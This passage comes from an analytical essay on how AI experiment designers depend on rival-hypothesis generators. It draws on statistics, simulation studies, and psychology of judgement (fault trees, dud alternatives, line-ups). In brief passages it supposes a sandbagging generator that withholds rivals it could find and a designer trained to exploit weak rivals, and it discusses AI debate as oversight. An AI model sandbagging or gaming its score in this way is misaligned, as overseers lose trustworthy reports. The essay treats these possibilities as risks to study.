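The philosopher Deborah Mayo's standard of severe testing applies here. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (Gelman and Shalizi, 2011) describes a *severe* test as one that would have had a high probability of detecting an error if one were present. For the claim that no strong rival exists, that probability is d. A search with a d of 0.2 is not a severe test of the claim, even if it produces a long report.

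Severity also applies to experiments. If iron binding is the true explanation, experiment 1 has only a 0.05 chance of leaving the bacteria alive, so it would almost never expose the error in the enzyme hypothesis. Experiment 2, with added iron, would expose it with probability 0.90. But a laboratory would be unlikely to think of adding iron unless someone already suspected that iron was involved. Mayo's requirement explains why a test is weak, but it doesn't provide the rival hypothesis needed to design a better one.

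### The limit on repeated search

Running the generator many times may not make up for a low d, because the model may be unable to produce some rivals at all. The attempts are therefore not independent. If they were, and each had a 0.2 chance of finding any given strong rival, twenty attempts would miss only about 1% of strong rivals.

Suppose that 30% of strong rivals are invisible to the model and that each attempt finds any one of the others with probability 0.2. The share it still misses after n attempts is

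0.30 + 0.70 × 0.8ⁿ

The probability of missing a strong rival that exists is 86% after one attempt, 53% after five, 38% after ten and 31% after twenty. Further attempts can lower it by only about one percentage point. If p, the prior probability that a strong rival exists, is 0.5, then further searching by this model cannot bring that probability below 0.23.

A laboratory can't tell from the first few attempts how many rivals twenty attempts will miss. If it measured the single-attempt success rate, 14%, and assumed that every rival was equally easy to find, it would expect twenty attempts to miss 5% of them, but they actually miss 30%. Relying on a community of scientists has the same problem, since a thousand people who share an assumption may all overlook whatever contradicts it. Adding a second model lowers the 30% only if it finds some of the rivals the first misses, and models with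 similar training may not differ much.

### The explanation nobody listed

Since no search is perfect, a careful laboratory might add "something else" to its list. This *catch-all hypothesis* states that some explanation nobody has listed is true. It makes the list complete, which Bayes' rule requires if the results are to be probabilities, because probabilities must add up to one across every possible hypothesis. George Barnard's *The "catch-all" factor*, a 1962 discussion that the Error Statistics site reposted in 2015, argues that a catch-all is needed because nobody can ever list all the hypotheses that might explain a set of data.

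The difficulty comes when a result arrives, because to update on it the laboratory needs the probability of that result if the catch-all is true. In principle, this is the average of the result's probability under each unlisted explanation, weighted by how plausible that explanation is, but nobody can calculate the average without listing the explanations.

Suppose the enzyme hypothesis has a prior of 0.4, "no effect" 0.2 and the catch-all for unlisted explanations 0.4, and the bacteria die in experiment 2. The probability of the enzyme hypothesis would then be 0.97 if the unlisted explanations predicted survival for certain, but 0.47 if they predicted death for certain. Gelman and Shalizi deny that adding "none of the above" is a small technical repair. They note that even if someone could calculate its likelihood, including it would in general change the other probabilities substantially.

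Dellsén finds a parallel problem for people who rank explanations without using probabilities. Lipton had suggested comparing a hypothesis with its negation, which would cover every rival at once. Dellsén objects that the negation is effectively a strawman, since any explanation would beat it. For example, "it is not the case that a burglar broke in" does not explain a broken lock and overturned furniture.

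One solution is to compare only the listed hypotheses. Barnard pointed to likelihoods, which don't have to add up to one. When the bacteria die in experiment 1, the result is 19 times as probable under the enzyme hypothesis as under "no effect", whatever else might explain it. But the laboratory can then report only how the enzyme hypothesis compares with one poor rival, not how probable it is. If a reader takes "19 times better than no effect" to mean "probably true", the false assurance returns.

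Wenmackers and Romeijn (2015), in *New theory about old evidence*, keep the catch-all but describe it with a set of probability assignments. When someone thinks of a new theory, Wenmackers and Romeijn split it off from the catch-all and leave the ratios among the older hypotheses unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* gives a medical example, in which the discovery of a new disease turns part of "some other cause" into a named diagnosis. If the laboratory thought of iron binding, it would move part of the catch-all's 0.4 to the new explanation, and the enzyme hypothesis would remain twice as probable as "no effect". This is an honest way to update, but until the new idea arrives the laboratory may have only a range of probabilities, and a range from 0.47 to 0.97 is too wide to be much use.

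Gelman and Shalizi would give up the probability altogether. They criticise an idealised Bayesian agent that must begin with a prior covering every possibility and can never come to believe anything outside it. They argue that real scientists avoid this problem by checking whether their model could have produced the data. In their own study of American voting, they first assumed that income affected votes equally in every state. Graphs of the fitted model against survey data showed that it didn't fit, which led them to look for a better one. When they let the effect vary by state, they found a much larger gap between rich and poor voters in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut.

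Such checks need no list of rivals, but they could reveal a problem with the enzyme hypothesis only in experiment 2, because it and iron binding predict the same results in experiment 1. Passing a check supports a model only if a false model would probably have failed, as Gelman and Shalizi acknowledge by appealing to severity.

A good search can also make the catch-all matter less. Suppose an unlisted strong rival exists with probability 0.5. If it exists, the priors are 0.4 for the enzyme hypothesis, 0.2 for "no effect" and 0.4 for the unlisted rival. If it doesn't, they are 0.67 for the enzyme hypothesis and 0.33 for "no effect". A strong rival by definition survives the obvious experiment about as well as the hypothesis does, so if the rival is true, the chance that the bacteria die in experiment 1 is about 0.95. In experiment 2 that chance could be anything from zero to one. The table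 shows belief in the enzyme hypothesis after the bacteria die in one experiment or the other.

| Search for rivals | Chance that an unlisted strong rival exists | Belief after a kill in experiment 1 | Belief after a kill in experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.69 to 0.97 |
| Nothing found, d = 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.72 to 0.97 |
| Nothing found, d = 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.92 | 0.92 to 0.97 |
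| Possibility ignored | 0 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

A weak generator is barely better than none, but a strong one narrows the range after experiment 2 to five percentage points, even though nobody has worked out what the catch-all predicts. The laboratory can claim the narrower range only if it has grounds for its value of d. It could estimate d by checking how often the generator finds *planted rivals*, which are strong rivals that investigators already know and withhold from it. However, a sandbagging generator might find those and still hold back others.

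## Simulations in which every candidate misses the truth

A laboratory can't count how often its lists of candidates leave out the truth, because it doesn't know the truth. Investigators who build a simulated world know its true mechanism, so they can leave it off every list and see how an experiment designer performs. Ma and colleagues proved that a designer can repeat an informative experiment forever without running the one that would refute its theory. They also tested the problem on 400 simulated systems.

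Each system was a set of equations for how some quantities change over time, and the designer's starting model lacked part of them. The missing part might be a response that levels off, an outside force, a dependence on the past or a distortion in the measurements. The starting model was therefore *misspecified*, meaning no choice of its parameters could reproduce the process behind the data. The designer began with eight experiments from a limited range of conditions and could run up to 32 more.

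Choosing 32 experiments where the candidate models disagreed led to the exact missing mechanism in 57.75% of systems, compared with 47% for experiments spread evenly over the possible conditions. Doubling the budget to 64 experiments raised the 57.75% only to 68%. Disagreement is a limited guide because candidates that share an omission may agree in conditions where they are all wrong, so the designer has no reason to test there. The method that Ma and colleagues propose reached 76.5% with 16 experiments and 89.5% with 32.

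### Proposing a mechanism together with its test

Their method works with *model classes*. A class is a form of equation with its numbers left open, such as all straight lines. Each round has five steps:

1. The system fits the current class to the data collected so far.
2. It considers 16 changes to the class, such as letting a response level off, and 32 possible experiments for each change.
3. It scores each pair of change and experiment by how far the changed model's predictions differ from the closest predictions that the current class can make. The current class must use the same parameter values in every experiment.
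4. It runs an experiment from one of the best pairs. Only this step uses up the budget.
5. It updates the evidence against the current class, and changes the class only if that evidence passes a threshold set in advance.

The score in step 3 is the discrimination score with the roles exchanged. The proposed change is now the hypothesis, and every member of the current class is a rival, so a proposal scores well only if the current theory can't reproduce its predictions. The final ranking also depends on complexity, cost and the reliability of the predictions. The system learned from 2,000 practice systems how to pair changes with experiments.

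The evidence in step 5 is a ratio:

E = (probability that the challenger gave the results in advance) / (highest probability that any single member of the current class gives the same results)

The *challenger* is the set of predictions that the system makes from a proposed change before seeing each result. The system picks the best-fitting member of the current class after seeing the results, which gives the current class an advantage. If the class contains the truth, E never exceeds the winnings of a gambler who starts with one unit and plays a fair game. Such a gambler has at most a 1 in 40 chance of ever reaching 40 units. The system rejects its first class when E reaches 40, its second at 120 and its third at 240, which keeps the total chance of rejecting a correct class to 5% or less.

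In the bacterial example, suppose that the enzyme hypothesis is the current class, with its probabilities fixed, and that iron binding supplies the challenger's predictions. Each time the bacteria survive experiment 2, with added iron, E is multiplied by 0.90/0.10, or 9. Two survivals in a row raise E from 1 to 81, which is enough to reject the enzyme hypothesis. Experiment 1 can't separate the two explanations, so it leaves E at 1.

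The challenger doesn't have to be right. A challenger that left out iron and gave survival in experiment 2 a probability of 0.5 would multiply E by 5 at each survival, and E would pass 40 at the third. A laboratory can therefore reject a theory before it has a replacement, if it runs an experiment in which the theory fails.

The 5% limit applies only to rejecting a correct class. Nothing guarantees that the system will reject a wrong class, and failing to reject one leads to false assurance. In the simulations, the system rejected 93.9% of wrong classes when the error was recoverable and 80.5% when the error was hard to distinguish. The harder cases also took about twice as many experiments.

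### Where the improvement comes from

The table gives results with a budget of 32 experiments. Some methods stopped early, so the average number of experiments varies.

| How the method works | Exact mechanism recovered | Experiments used | Candidate models fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreads experiments evenly | 47% | 30.9 | 38 |
| Chooses experiments where candidates disagree | 57.75% | 28.7 | 41 |
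| Changes the model when its errors look large | 62% | 25.1 | 45 |
| Uses a much larger fixed list of candidates | 77% | 26.8 | 422 |
| Uses the evidence ratio, but picks changes and experiments separately | 79.5% | 21.6 | 68 |
| Picks each change together with its experiment | 89.5% | 18.7 | 46 |

A longer list of candidates helped a great deal, but it required fitting nine times as many models as the best method and still recovered fewer mechanisms. The last two rows use the same test of a class, so the ten-point difference between them comes mostly from choosing an explanation and its experiment together. When Ma and colleagues let the score use different parameter values for the current class in each experiment, recovery dropped to 70.5%.

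The paired method also outperformed separate choice on systems that Ma and colleagues didn't build, though less dramatically. On two public collections of equations, it recovered 69.8% and 73.3% of systems, while separate choice recovered 57.1% and 60%. In a set of simulated physics worlds, it succeeded in 42 of 55 trials, compared with 34 for separate choice. But five of the eight extra successes came from a single world, and neither method solved a world with extra dimensions.

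### When the truth can't be expressed

In all 400 systems, the AI was able to propose the missing mechanism. Ma and colleagues therefore built another 200 with mechanisms it could not express, such as abrupt switching and some kinds of dependence on a system's earlier states. The correct answer was to reject the current class of models and report that no available change would repair it. The AI did so in 88% of cases and endorsed a wrong model in 5.5%.

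That 5.5% is the closest thing in these studies to a measured rate of false assurance, and the rate depends heavily on the method. It was 14% when the system chose changes and experiments separately, and 31% with evenly spread experiments. LLM-ACES, a system in which a language model suggests terms for the equations, accepted a wrong model in 26% of cases. A poor choice of experiments thus leaves wrong models looking adequate, as well as slowing discovery.

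Even a 5.5% rate of endorsing wrong models could produce many errors in a field where the truth usually lies outside the vocabulary. Suppose that this were the case for nine in ten systems, and that the method found the right model for 89.5% of the rest. Of every thousand systems, it would endorse a wrong model for about 50 and the right one for about 90, so more than a third of its endorsements would be wrong.

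### Random experiments and the illusion of success

In *Against theory-motivated experimentation in science*, a preprint circulating by 2022, Dubova, Moskvichev and Zollman reached a much less favourable view of using theories to choose experiments. They simulated groups of five or ten scientists studying a world with 20 or 100 measurable properties. Each experiment fixed the value of one property and measured others. Each scientist's theory was a small neural network that compressed an observation into three or six numbers and used them to approximate the original. Most of these worlds were too complicated for such a theory to capture fully, so in effect every candidate missed some of the truth.

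The groups followed different strategies until they had collected 300 observations. Dubova and colleagues then measured each theory's error twice, on the data its own group had collected and on 10,000 fresh samples from the world. They call success on the group's own data "subjective" and success on the fresh samples "objective". The table shows the average difference in error between each strategy and random choice over 9,060 simulations, in the model's own units.

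| Strategy | Where it looks next | Error on the group's own data | Error on the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | Near results that the theory explains well | 433 lower | 1,228 higher |
| Disagreement | Near results on which two theories differ | 405 lower | 667 higher |
| Falsification | Near results that the theory explains badly | 276 lower | 657 higher |
| Novelty | Far from all earlier results | 158 higher | 262 higher |

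All three theory-driven strategies performed worse than random choice, but they looked better to the simulated scientists using them because they gathered a narrower set of observations, which were easier to explain. Seeking disagreement, the strategy closest to a reward for discriminating between hypotheses, did about as badly as seeking falsification. The ranking of strategies stayed the same when Dubova and colleagues first trained the theories on up to 100 random observations per scientist.

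The error would be hard to notice in practice. Among groups using the same strategy, those whose theories fitted their own data better also tended to have theories that described the world more accurately. A laboratory that compared its own teams would therefore conclude that fit was a reliable sign of accuracy. Fit stops being reliable only when groups using different strategies are compared, and a laboratory with a single way of choosing experiments never makes that comparison.

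The journal *Collective Intelligence* published the study, on whether random choice can lead to better theories, in February 2026. In the Santa Fe Institute's *reassessing the scientific method*, Dubova says the simulated scientists developed "an illusion of progress", but cautions that it is too early for human scientists to give up carefully designed experiments.

That caution seems right, because the simulation handicaps theory-driven choice in two ways. Its theory-driven scientists could look only near an observation they already had, so they never looked for places where theories disagreed about something new. The final measure also averages over the whole world, which favours broad coverage. Dubova and colleagues acknowledge that a group of specialists, each with a good theory of one region, would get no credit for those theories.

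### Why theory-driven choice won in *ATLAS*

In *ATLAS*, a system needed five to ten times fewer experiments when theory guided its choices than when it chose at random. Its task was to work out the algorithm a simulated learner used to choose repeatedly between options, some of which gave a reward. Each experiment was a schedule of rewards. The system started with two random schedules and trained a set of small neural networks of varying complexity on the results. It then searched for the schedule on which the plausible networks disagreed most, ran it, and trained new networks from scratch.

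Both learners tested recovered the correct structure in all eight runs after 100 experiments chosen this way. Random schedules needed 1,000 experiments. Schedules of a kind that human experts use also needed 1,000 for one learner, and with them the other learner never recovered the structure in all eight runs.

This result differs from Dubova's in several ways, most importantly because the networks in *ATLAS* could represent the true algorithm. Dubova's scientists also revised their theories as data arrived, but those theories stayed the same size and most could never have been right. When candidates can represent the truth, their disagreement shows which questions still need an answer, but otherwise they may differ over details while sharing the same large mistake.

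*ATLAS* could also search the whole range of schedules, rather than staying near old results. Random choice is also a much weaker baseline when an informative experiment needs a pattern. The optimised schedules contained long blocks in which only one option gave rewards. If coin flips set the rewards for two options, the chance that a particular option would be the only one rewarded throughout a given stretch of ten trials is about one in a million.

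*ATLAS* acknowledges that random experiments sometimes work better when the truth is complex or the candidate models are too restricted, and it cites Dubova's study as an example. The results of Ma and colleagues fit this reading. Choosing experiments on which the models disagreed beat spreading experiments evenly, but a system that could add the missing mechanism beat both by a wide margin. The quality of a rival generator's new proposals therefore matters at every round. The designer is in roughly the position of *ATLAS* if the generator keeps supplying better explanations as results arrive, but if it only offers variations on the same idea, the designer is closer to Dubova's scientists, accumulating data that its theories fit well.

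### What statisticians have tried

The usual Bayesian method uses the same model to predict what an experiment would reveal and to analyse the data. In *Bayesian decision-theoretic design of experiments under an alternative model*, Overstall and McGree (2019) use separate models for these tasks. The experimenter still plans to analyse the data with a simple model, but chooses the experiment by averaging over data generated by a different one. In one example, the analysis uses a regression, while the alternative model lets every combination of treatments have its own average response. In another, the fitted model gets curved relationships slightly wrong, and the resulting designs are a compromise between standard Bayesian designs and designs that spread measurements evenly.

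Someone still has to supply the alternative model, so the method doesn't remove the problem of the missing rival. But that model doesn't have to specify a mechanism. It can just give each treatment its own average, which a laboratory could write down without having thought of iron binding. Such a model is a useful fallback when the rival generator is weak, though it covers only treatments that someone has already thought of trying.

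Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, present a method that can give less weight to results far from what the model predicts. In their demonstration, an experimenter takes measurements to locate two hidden sources of a signal. When some of the measurements are corrupted, the standard method explores badly and fails to locate both sources, while theirs succeeds. Giving surprising results less weight is sensible if they come from faulty equipment, but if they come from a mechanism missing from the model, it could play down the results that would reveal that mechanism. The paper claims robustness only to outliers and wrong assumptions about noise, and it points out that many other robust methods still assume that the true model is on a known list.

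A simpler remedy is to reserve some experiments for coverage, regardless of the theory. Ma and colleagues' system gives coverage a weight of 10%, although their main comparisons don't isolate its effect. Dubova's theory-driven scientists had a similar safeguard. They made their first ten observations at random and one in ten after that, so about a quarter of the data was random in a group of five working separately. They still did worse than scientists who made all their observations at random.

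A small reserve of random experiments can easily miss a missing mechanism's effects. If the mechanism is detectable in a tenth of all possible experiments, three random experiments have a 27% chance of including at least one of those experiments, and ten have a 65% chance. Even then, the surprising result helps only if someone checks it directly against the theory, so coverage probably works better alongside the evidence ratio than as a replacement for a good generator.

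### From simulated worlds to laboratories

These simulations all start from a fixed set of possible experiments. Real researchers have to create that set, and theory shapes it before they can apply any strategy for choosing from it. *How much should theories guide learning through experiments?* (2022), a commentary on Dubova's preprint, describes a hypothetical researcher who studies charts and randomly picks the chart types, the judgement task and the kind of data. Someone still has to decide which chart types and tasks can be picked. Dubova and colleagues concede that perfectly random experimentation may be impossible for this reason.

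The simulated experiments were also cheap and repeatable. Ma and colleagues say that expensive or irreversible interventions would need richer proposals and a more efficient search, and *ATLAS* has not yet been used to choose experiments on living subjects. Dubova and colleagues note that theory-driven experiments may be faster or easier to carry out, an advantage their model does not include.

The percentages depend on which mechanisms the investigators hid. Ma and colleagues chose the 200 inexpressible mechanisms from four types that they could describe and simulate, but the rival that defeats a real hypothesis may be of a type nobody has described. The 88% is therefore a detection rate for those four types, and a laboratory can't assume the same rate for the mechanisms its own candidates leave out.

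## How weak alternatives mislead people and human research

Psychologists can test people roughly as Ma and colleagues tested simulated systems, by leaving a known explanation off a list and seeing whether anyone notices. They have also added explanations that nobody would take seriously. Either change can make people more confident in the other explanations on the list.

### Removing branches from a fault tree

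A *fault tree* is a diagram that sorts the ways something can go wrong into branches. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, used one to ask college students why a car might fail to start. Ninety-three students saw a tree with six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, plus a branch for "all other problems". Two groups of 29 and 26 saw trees with three of the named branches missing. The instructions warned everyone that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility. The students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each branch caused.

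Students who noticed that branches were missing should have added their share to the "all other problems" branch. The table gives the average share that people assigned to that branch, as reported in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980).

| Who judged, and which branches were missing | Full tree | Pruned tree | Pruned tree, if people had adjusted fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students; starting system, ignition and mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
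| Students; battery, fuel and engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics; starting system, ignition and mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

People gave most of the missing share to the branches they could still see. In the first row, the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%. A second study replicated this result and also found that people who saw a pruned tree thought a car was less likely to fail to start.

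The mechanics averaged about 15 years of experience, and Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved 41% of the missing share to "all other problems", while students with the same pruned tree moved only 16%. Only 29 mechanics took part, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* found a difference in the same direction. People who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, although they too failed to adjust completely.

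Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people give too little weight to causes missing from a fault tree. The first is availability, since a missing branch brings no examples to mind. The second is ambiguity, because someone who sees no ignition branch may count some ignition faults under the battery. The third is credibility, since people may trust whoever drew the tree to have included the causes that matter. Trusting the list can be reasonable if whoever made it is good at finding alternatives.

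The catch-all hypothesis would protect much less against false assurance if readers underweighted it as the students did. In the bacterial example, iron binding has a prior of 0.4. Suppose the generator misses it, and a reader moves only 16% of that 0.4 to "something else", leaving the enzyme hypothesis and "no effect" to share the rest in their original proportions. If the unlisted explanation predicts death as strongly as iron binding does, the reader's belief in the enzyme hypothesis after the bacteria die in experiment 1 would be 0.89, compared with 0.76 for a reader who adjusted like the mechanics and 0.49 for one who saw the full list. Printing "other explanations are possible" under the generator's list therefore helps little unless readers give those explanations a substantial probability.

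### Adding alternatives that nobody believes

*The Dud-Alternative Effect in Likelihood Judgment* (Windschitl and Chambers, 2004) reports six experiments with psychology students at the University of Iowa. In one question, students rated how likely it was that pizza had come first in a survey of American children's favourite dinners. One version listed hamburger as the only alternative, and the other added eggplant parmesan and grilled fish, implausible alternatives that the paper calls *duds*. Pizza's average rating was 9.43 out of 11 with the short list and 9.96 with the long one.

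Feeling more confident of winning because more competitors have joined has to be an error, since another possible winner can only take probability away from the others. In a raffle experiment, 41 students imagined holding 39 tickets against one opponent with 31, and on average rated their gut feeling about winning at 6.23 out of 9. Adding two players with 2 and 3 tickets cut the true chance of winning from 56% to 52%, but the average rating rose to 6.81. The effect needs very weak alternatives, or duds. When the extra players held more tickets than duds but still fewer than the main opponent, ratings across eight sets of raffles did not rise significantly.

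Windschitl and Chambers lean towards explaining this as a contrast effect, in which comparing the favourite with each dud makes the case for the favourite feel stronger. In a further experiment, they asked 38 students how much children like pizza compared with all dinner foods, along with nine similar questions. The foods listed with the question should not have affected a comparison with all dinner foods, yet the average rating was 7.62 out of 9 with duds on the list and 7.20 without them.

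The answer format mattered a great deal, as the next table shows. A different group of students used each format, and both figures in a row come from the same group, such as the 44 students in the first row.

| Questions | Form of answer | Without duds | With duds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten about surveys | Rating from 1 to 11 | 8.55 | 9.37 |
| Ten about surveys | Bet of up to $5 | $3.36 | $3.77 |
| Ten about surveys | Percentage | 67.3% | 68.6% (not significant) |
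| Eighteen about facts | Rating from 1 to 11 | 7.31 | 8.07 |
| Eighteen about facts | Bet of up to $5 | $2.92 | $3.28 |
| Eighteen about facts | Percentage | 57.7% | 59.2% (not significant) |

The bets were hypothetical, but they suggest that duds change how sure people feel, not just how they use a rating scale. Percentages seem to remind people that the chances have to add up to 100%. In the last experiment, 193 students judged raffles after being told to be as accurate as possible. Those who gave percentages at their own pace lowered their estimates by 3.8 points when duds were added, which is the right direction. Those who marked an unnumbered line after a three-second look raised theirs by 4.0 points. Windschitl and Krizan (2005), in *Contingent Approaches to Making Likelihood Judgments about Polychotomous Cases*, likewise found in two raffle experiments that time pressure and unnumbered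 scales pushed people towards this kind of error.

Other researchers have since reported the dud effect in tests of memory and in judgements about what people see, so it is probably real. A laboratory could avoid it fairly easily by asking its reviewers for percentages and giving them time to think. The error with the fault trees is harder to fix, because those students also gave numbers, without hurrying, and still overlooked what was missing.

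### Police line-ups and a measure of plausibility

A police line-up places a suspect among *fillers*, people the police know are innocent. *The Dud Effect* (Charman, Wells and Joy, 2011) tested whether fillers who look nothing like the culprit, or "duds", make witnesses more confident. According to Loterre, an online scientific thesaurus, participants viewed a crime and then tried to pick out the culprit from a line-up that did not contain him. When the line-up included duds, participants who chose someone resembling the culprit were more confident in their choice, even though every identification was wrong. According to the Psychonomic Society's *Deliberately monitoring your memory can sometimes lead to more memory errors*, studies have found that duds make witnesses both more likely to choose the suspect and more confident.

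Psychologists disagree about whether witnesses judge each face against the others in the line-up or separately against their memory. Replacing an ordinary filler with a dud can't easily settle this, because the dud differs both from the remembered culprit and from everyone else in the line-up.

Line-up researchers have a practical way to check whether fillers are plausible. They recruit *mock witnesses*, who never saw the crime, give them the real witness's description and ask them to pick out the suspect. In a fair line-up of six, the suspect should attract about a sixth of the choices. If most mock witnesses choose the suspect, the fillers aren't doing their job. The line-up's *effective size* turns these choices into a single number. One common version, due to the psychologist Colin Tredoux, is

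effective size = 1 / Σ pᵢ²

where pᵢ is the share of mock witnesses who choose person i. If all six people attract equal shares, the effective size is 6. If the suspect attracts 75% and each filler 5%, it is 1.7, so the police have lined up six people but given the witness fewer than two real options.

A laboratory could grade a generator's list in the same way. Suppose it tells a group of chemists that a compound killed bacteria and asks them to choose the likeliest explanation, without saying which one it favours. If 95% choose the enzyme and 5% choose "no effect", the effective size is 1.1. Padding the list by splitting "no effect" into five versions that attract 1% each leaves the effective size at 1.1. If the laboratory adds iron binding to the list and the shares become 48% for the enzyme, 48% for iron and 4% for no effect, the effective size rises to 2.2.

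The measure has two weaknesses as a test of rival explanations. Mock witnesses can only grade the explanations on the list, and a strong but unfamiliar one may attract few votes. The measure can also increase when a rival only rewords another explanation. For example, "the compound stops an enzyme from working" might take half the votes from "the compound blocks an enzyme", which would nearly double the effective size without giving the designer anything new to test.

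Line-up researchers have found a version of the second problem. When a filler looks too much like the suspect, witnesses find it harder to recognise a guilty suspect. In one experiment where every filler matched the witness's description, witnesses identified more guilty suspects, without more false identifications, when the fillers otherwise looked unlike the suspect. The advantage reversed when the researchers matched fillers to the perpetrator's actual appearance, but the police don't usually know what the perpetrator looks like. A strong rival hypothesis has to fit the data so far, much as those fillers had to match the witness's description.

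### Critics who only play the part

Peter Wason's rule-discovery task showed that people tend to test examples that fit their own guess. To counter this, groups sometimes appoint a devil's advocate to argue the other side. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) compared this practice with real disagreement. Some groups included a person who sincerely held a minority view. Others had an assigned devil's advocate whose real opinion was either unknown to the group, known to match the assigned argument, or known to oppose it.

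The sincere dissenter did more than any of the three advocates to stimulate original solutions from the rest of the group. One of those advocates was known to believe the argument, so sincerity alone didn't make the role as effective as real dissent. Perhaps people discount a criticism once they know someone was told to make it. They might also find it harder to dismiss a colleague who accepts being unpopular.

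Nemeth and colleagues measured how other people responded to an assigned critic, not how hard the critic searched for objections. A rival generator is always an assigned critic, so scientists reading its list might well dismiss rivals that a machine produced on request. A designer's discrimination score, however, is the same whether or not anyone takes the listed rivals seriously. The more relevant worry is that a model told to object will stop at the first objection that sounds adequate, and an experiment on group discussion can't show how often that happens.

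### Weak comparisons in published research

Human researchers also choose their own comparisons, and they are often rewarded when their method wins. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning for fluid-related partial differential equations*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) reviewed papers that use machine learning to solve equations such as those for the motion of fluids. Of the 76 papers that claimed to outperform a standard numerical method, 60 (79%) used a weak baseline. A baseline can be weak because the standard method is inefficient, or because it is made to calculate a far more accurate answer than the new system and the two are then compared on speed.

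Researchers could have produced the 79% figure without choosing weak baselines on purpose, since experts in machine learning may not know the best numerical methods. Selection also affects the figure, because it covers only papers that claimed a win. If half of all projects unintentionally used a weak baseline, and a new method beat a weak baseline 90% of the time and a strong one 25% of the time, 78% of the wins would be against weak baselines. The review's figure also depends on its authors' judgement of what counts as weak, and a paper with a weak baseline may still describe a good method.

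The motive is clearer in drug trials. Heres and colleagues (2006) examined trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs directly with one another. Their title summarises the results: *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*. Drug companies had sponsored 33 of the 42 reports, and about 90% of the sponsored studies favoured the sponsor's drug. Heres and colleagues found possible sources of bias in the doses, how quickly doctors raised them, the choice of patients, the statistics and the wording of the conclusions. Giving the competing drug at a poor dose is very close to using a strawman, because the trial then tests only a weak version of a serious rival.

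The pattern may also have more innocent explanations. A company may pay for a trial only when it expects its drug to win, and it may leave disappointing results unpublished. Skill at picking winners can't fully explain the pattern, though, because trials of the same two drugs produced opposite conclusions under different sponsors. Both conclusions could be right if each company chose a measure on which its own drug really is better, but choosing the measure to suit the drug is one way to arrange a favourable comparison.

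### From people to a pair of models

The incentive is the part of the human evidence that carries over best to AI designers. A filter that keeps wins and ignores how strong the alternative was is enough to produce the 78%, even without bad intentions. Training a designer on its discrimination score applies such a filter to far more attempts than any scientific field makes. If anything, the human evidence understates the danger, because a researcher who sets up an easy comparison may feel some embarrassment or have a referee who notices.

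The dud effect carries over less directly. Adding a dud can't raise a discrimination score or the probability that Bayes' rule gives the hypothesis, but the effect can return wherever someone forms an overall impression of the list. A scientist skimming ten excluded rivals late in the day is working under conditions close to those in which Windschitl and Chambers found the largest errors. Some laboratories might ask another language model for that impression instead. Experiments on Iowa students can't establish whether a model would make the same mistake, but it would be easy to repeat the raffle questions with one.

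Tests on a model are easy to repeat, which is rarely true of studies of people. An investigator can't get independent answers by showing the same mechanic both the full fault tree and the pruned one, because the mechanic will remember the first. With a model, the investigator can start afresh each time, remove one known rival hypothesis, change the order of the rest and repeat the question a thousand times.

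Readers of drug trials know which competing drugs exist, and a rival manufacturer has good reason to publish a trial with the opposite result. Heres and colleagues could spot the contradiction because both sides had funded studies. If the designer and the generator both miss an explanation, nobody has a stake in it, so a laboratory that relies on these two models can't expect an opposing study to reveal the omission.

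## How capable the rival generator must be

A laboratory might require at least *capability parity* from a rival generator, meaning that the generator is as capable as the model it has to challenge. The laboratory would still have to decide whether to measure the generator against the experiment designer, whoever wrote the hypothesis, or the demands of the subject itself.

How capable the rival generator must be depends mostly on the subject. The designer's ability doesn't affect d, the generator's chance of finding a strong rival if there is one. Iron binding, for example, is just as hard to think of whether a brilliant model or a mediocre one chose the experiment. A cheap model might find every strong rival in an easy field, while the best model available might find very few in a hard one, even if it is as capable as the designer.

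A hypothesis's author, who may be a scientist or another model, affects d indirectly. Careful authors drop ideas that have an obvious strong rival, so the rivals that remain are harder to find. Suppose half the strong rivals to a careless author's hypotheses are easy to think of and half are hard, and the generator finds 90% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones. Its d is then 0.55. A careful author notices four in five of the easy rivals and abandons those hypotheses. Among the remaining hypotheses that have a strong rival, five in six have a hard one, so the same generator's d falls to 0.32.

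The designer's ability matters mostly in training, where a designer much more capable than the generator could more easily learn to exploit the rival hypotheses the generator misses. A generator as capable as the designer makes this harder, which is a good reason to want one.

A rival generator as capable as the designer still isn't enough. If both are copies of one model and one never connects the compound with iron, the other probably won't either. Iron binding is then a *shared blind spot*, an explanation that two models both miss because their developers built or trained them alike. Equal capability isn't always necessary, either. A model that does worse on general tests but was trained on more microbiology papers might propose iron binding immediately.

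### What the debate theorems prove

*AI debate*, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, is the nearest thing to a theory of how capable a critic must be. Two models argue for opposite answers to a question, and a less capable human judge picks the winner. The hope is that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly. The original analysis gave both debaters unlimited computing power, so it did not establish how much an honest debater would need in practice.

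Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) proved in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the honest side of a debate can win with limited computing power even if its opponent has no limit. In one simple version, a debater writes an argument of T steps, its opponent points to a step it claims is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The honest debater needs computing time roughly proportional to T × log T, which grows slightly faster than the length of the argument. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument gets.

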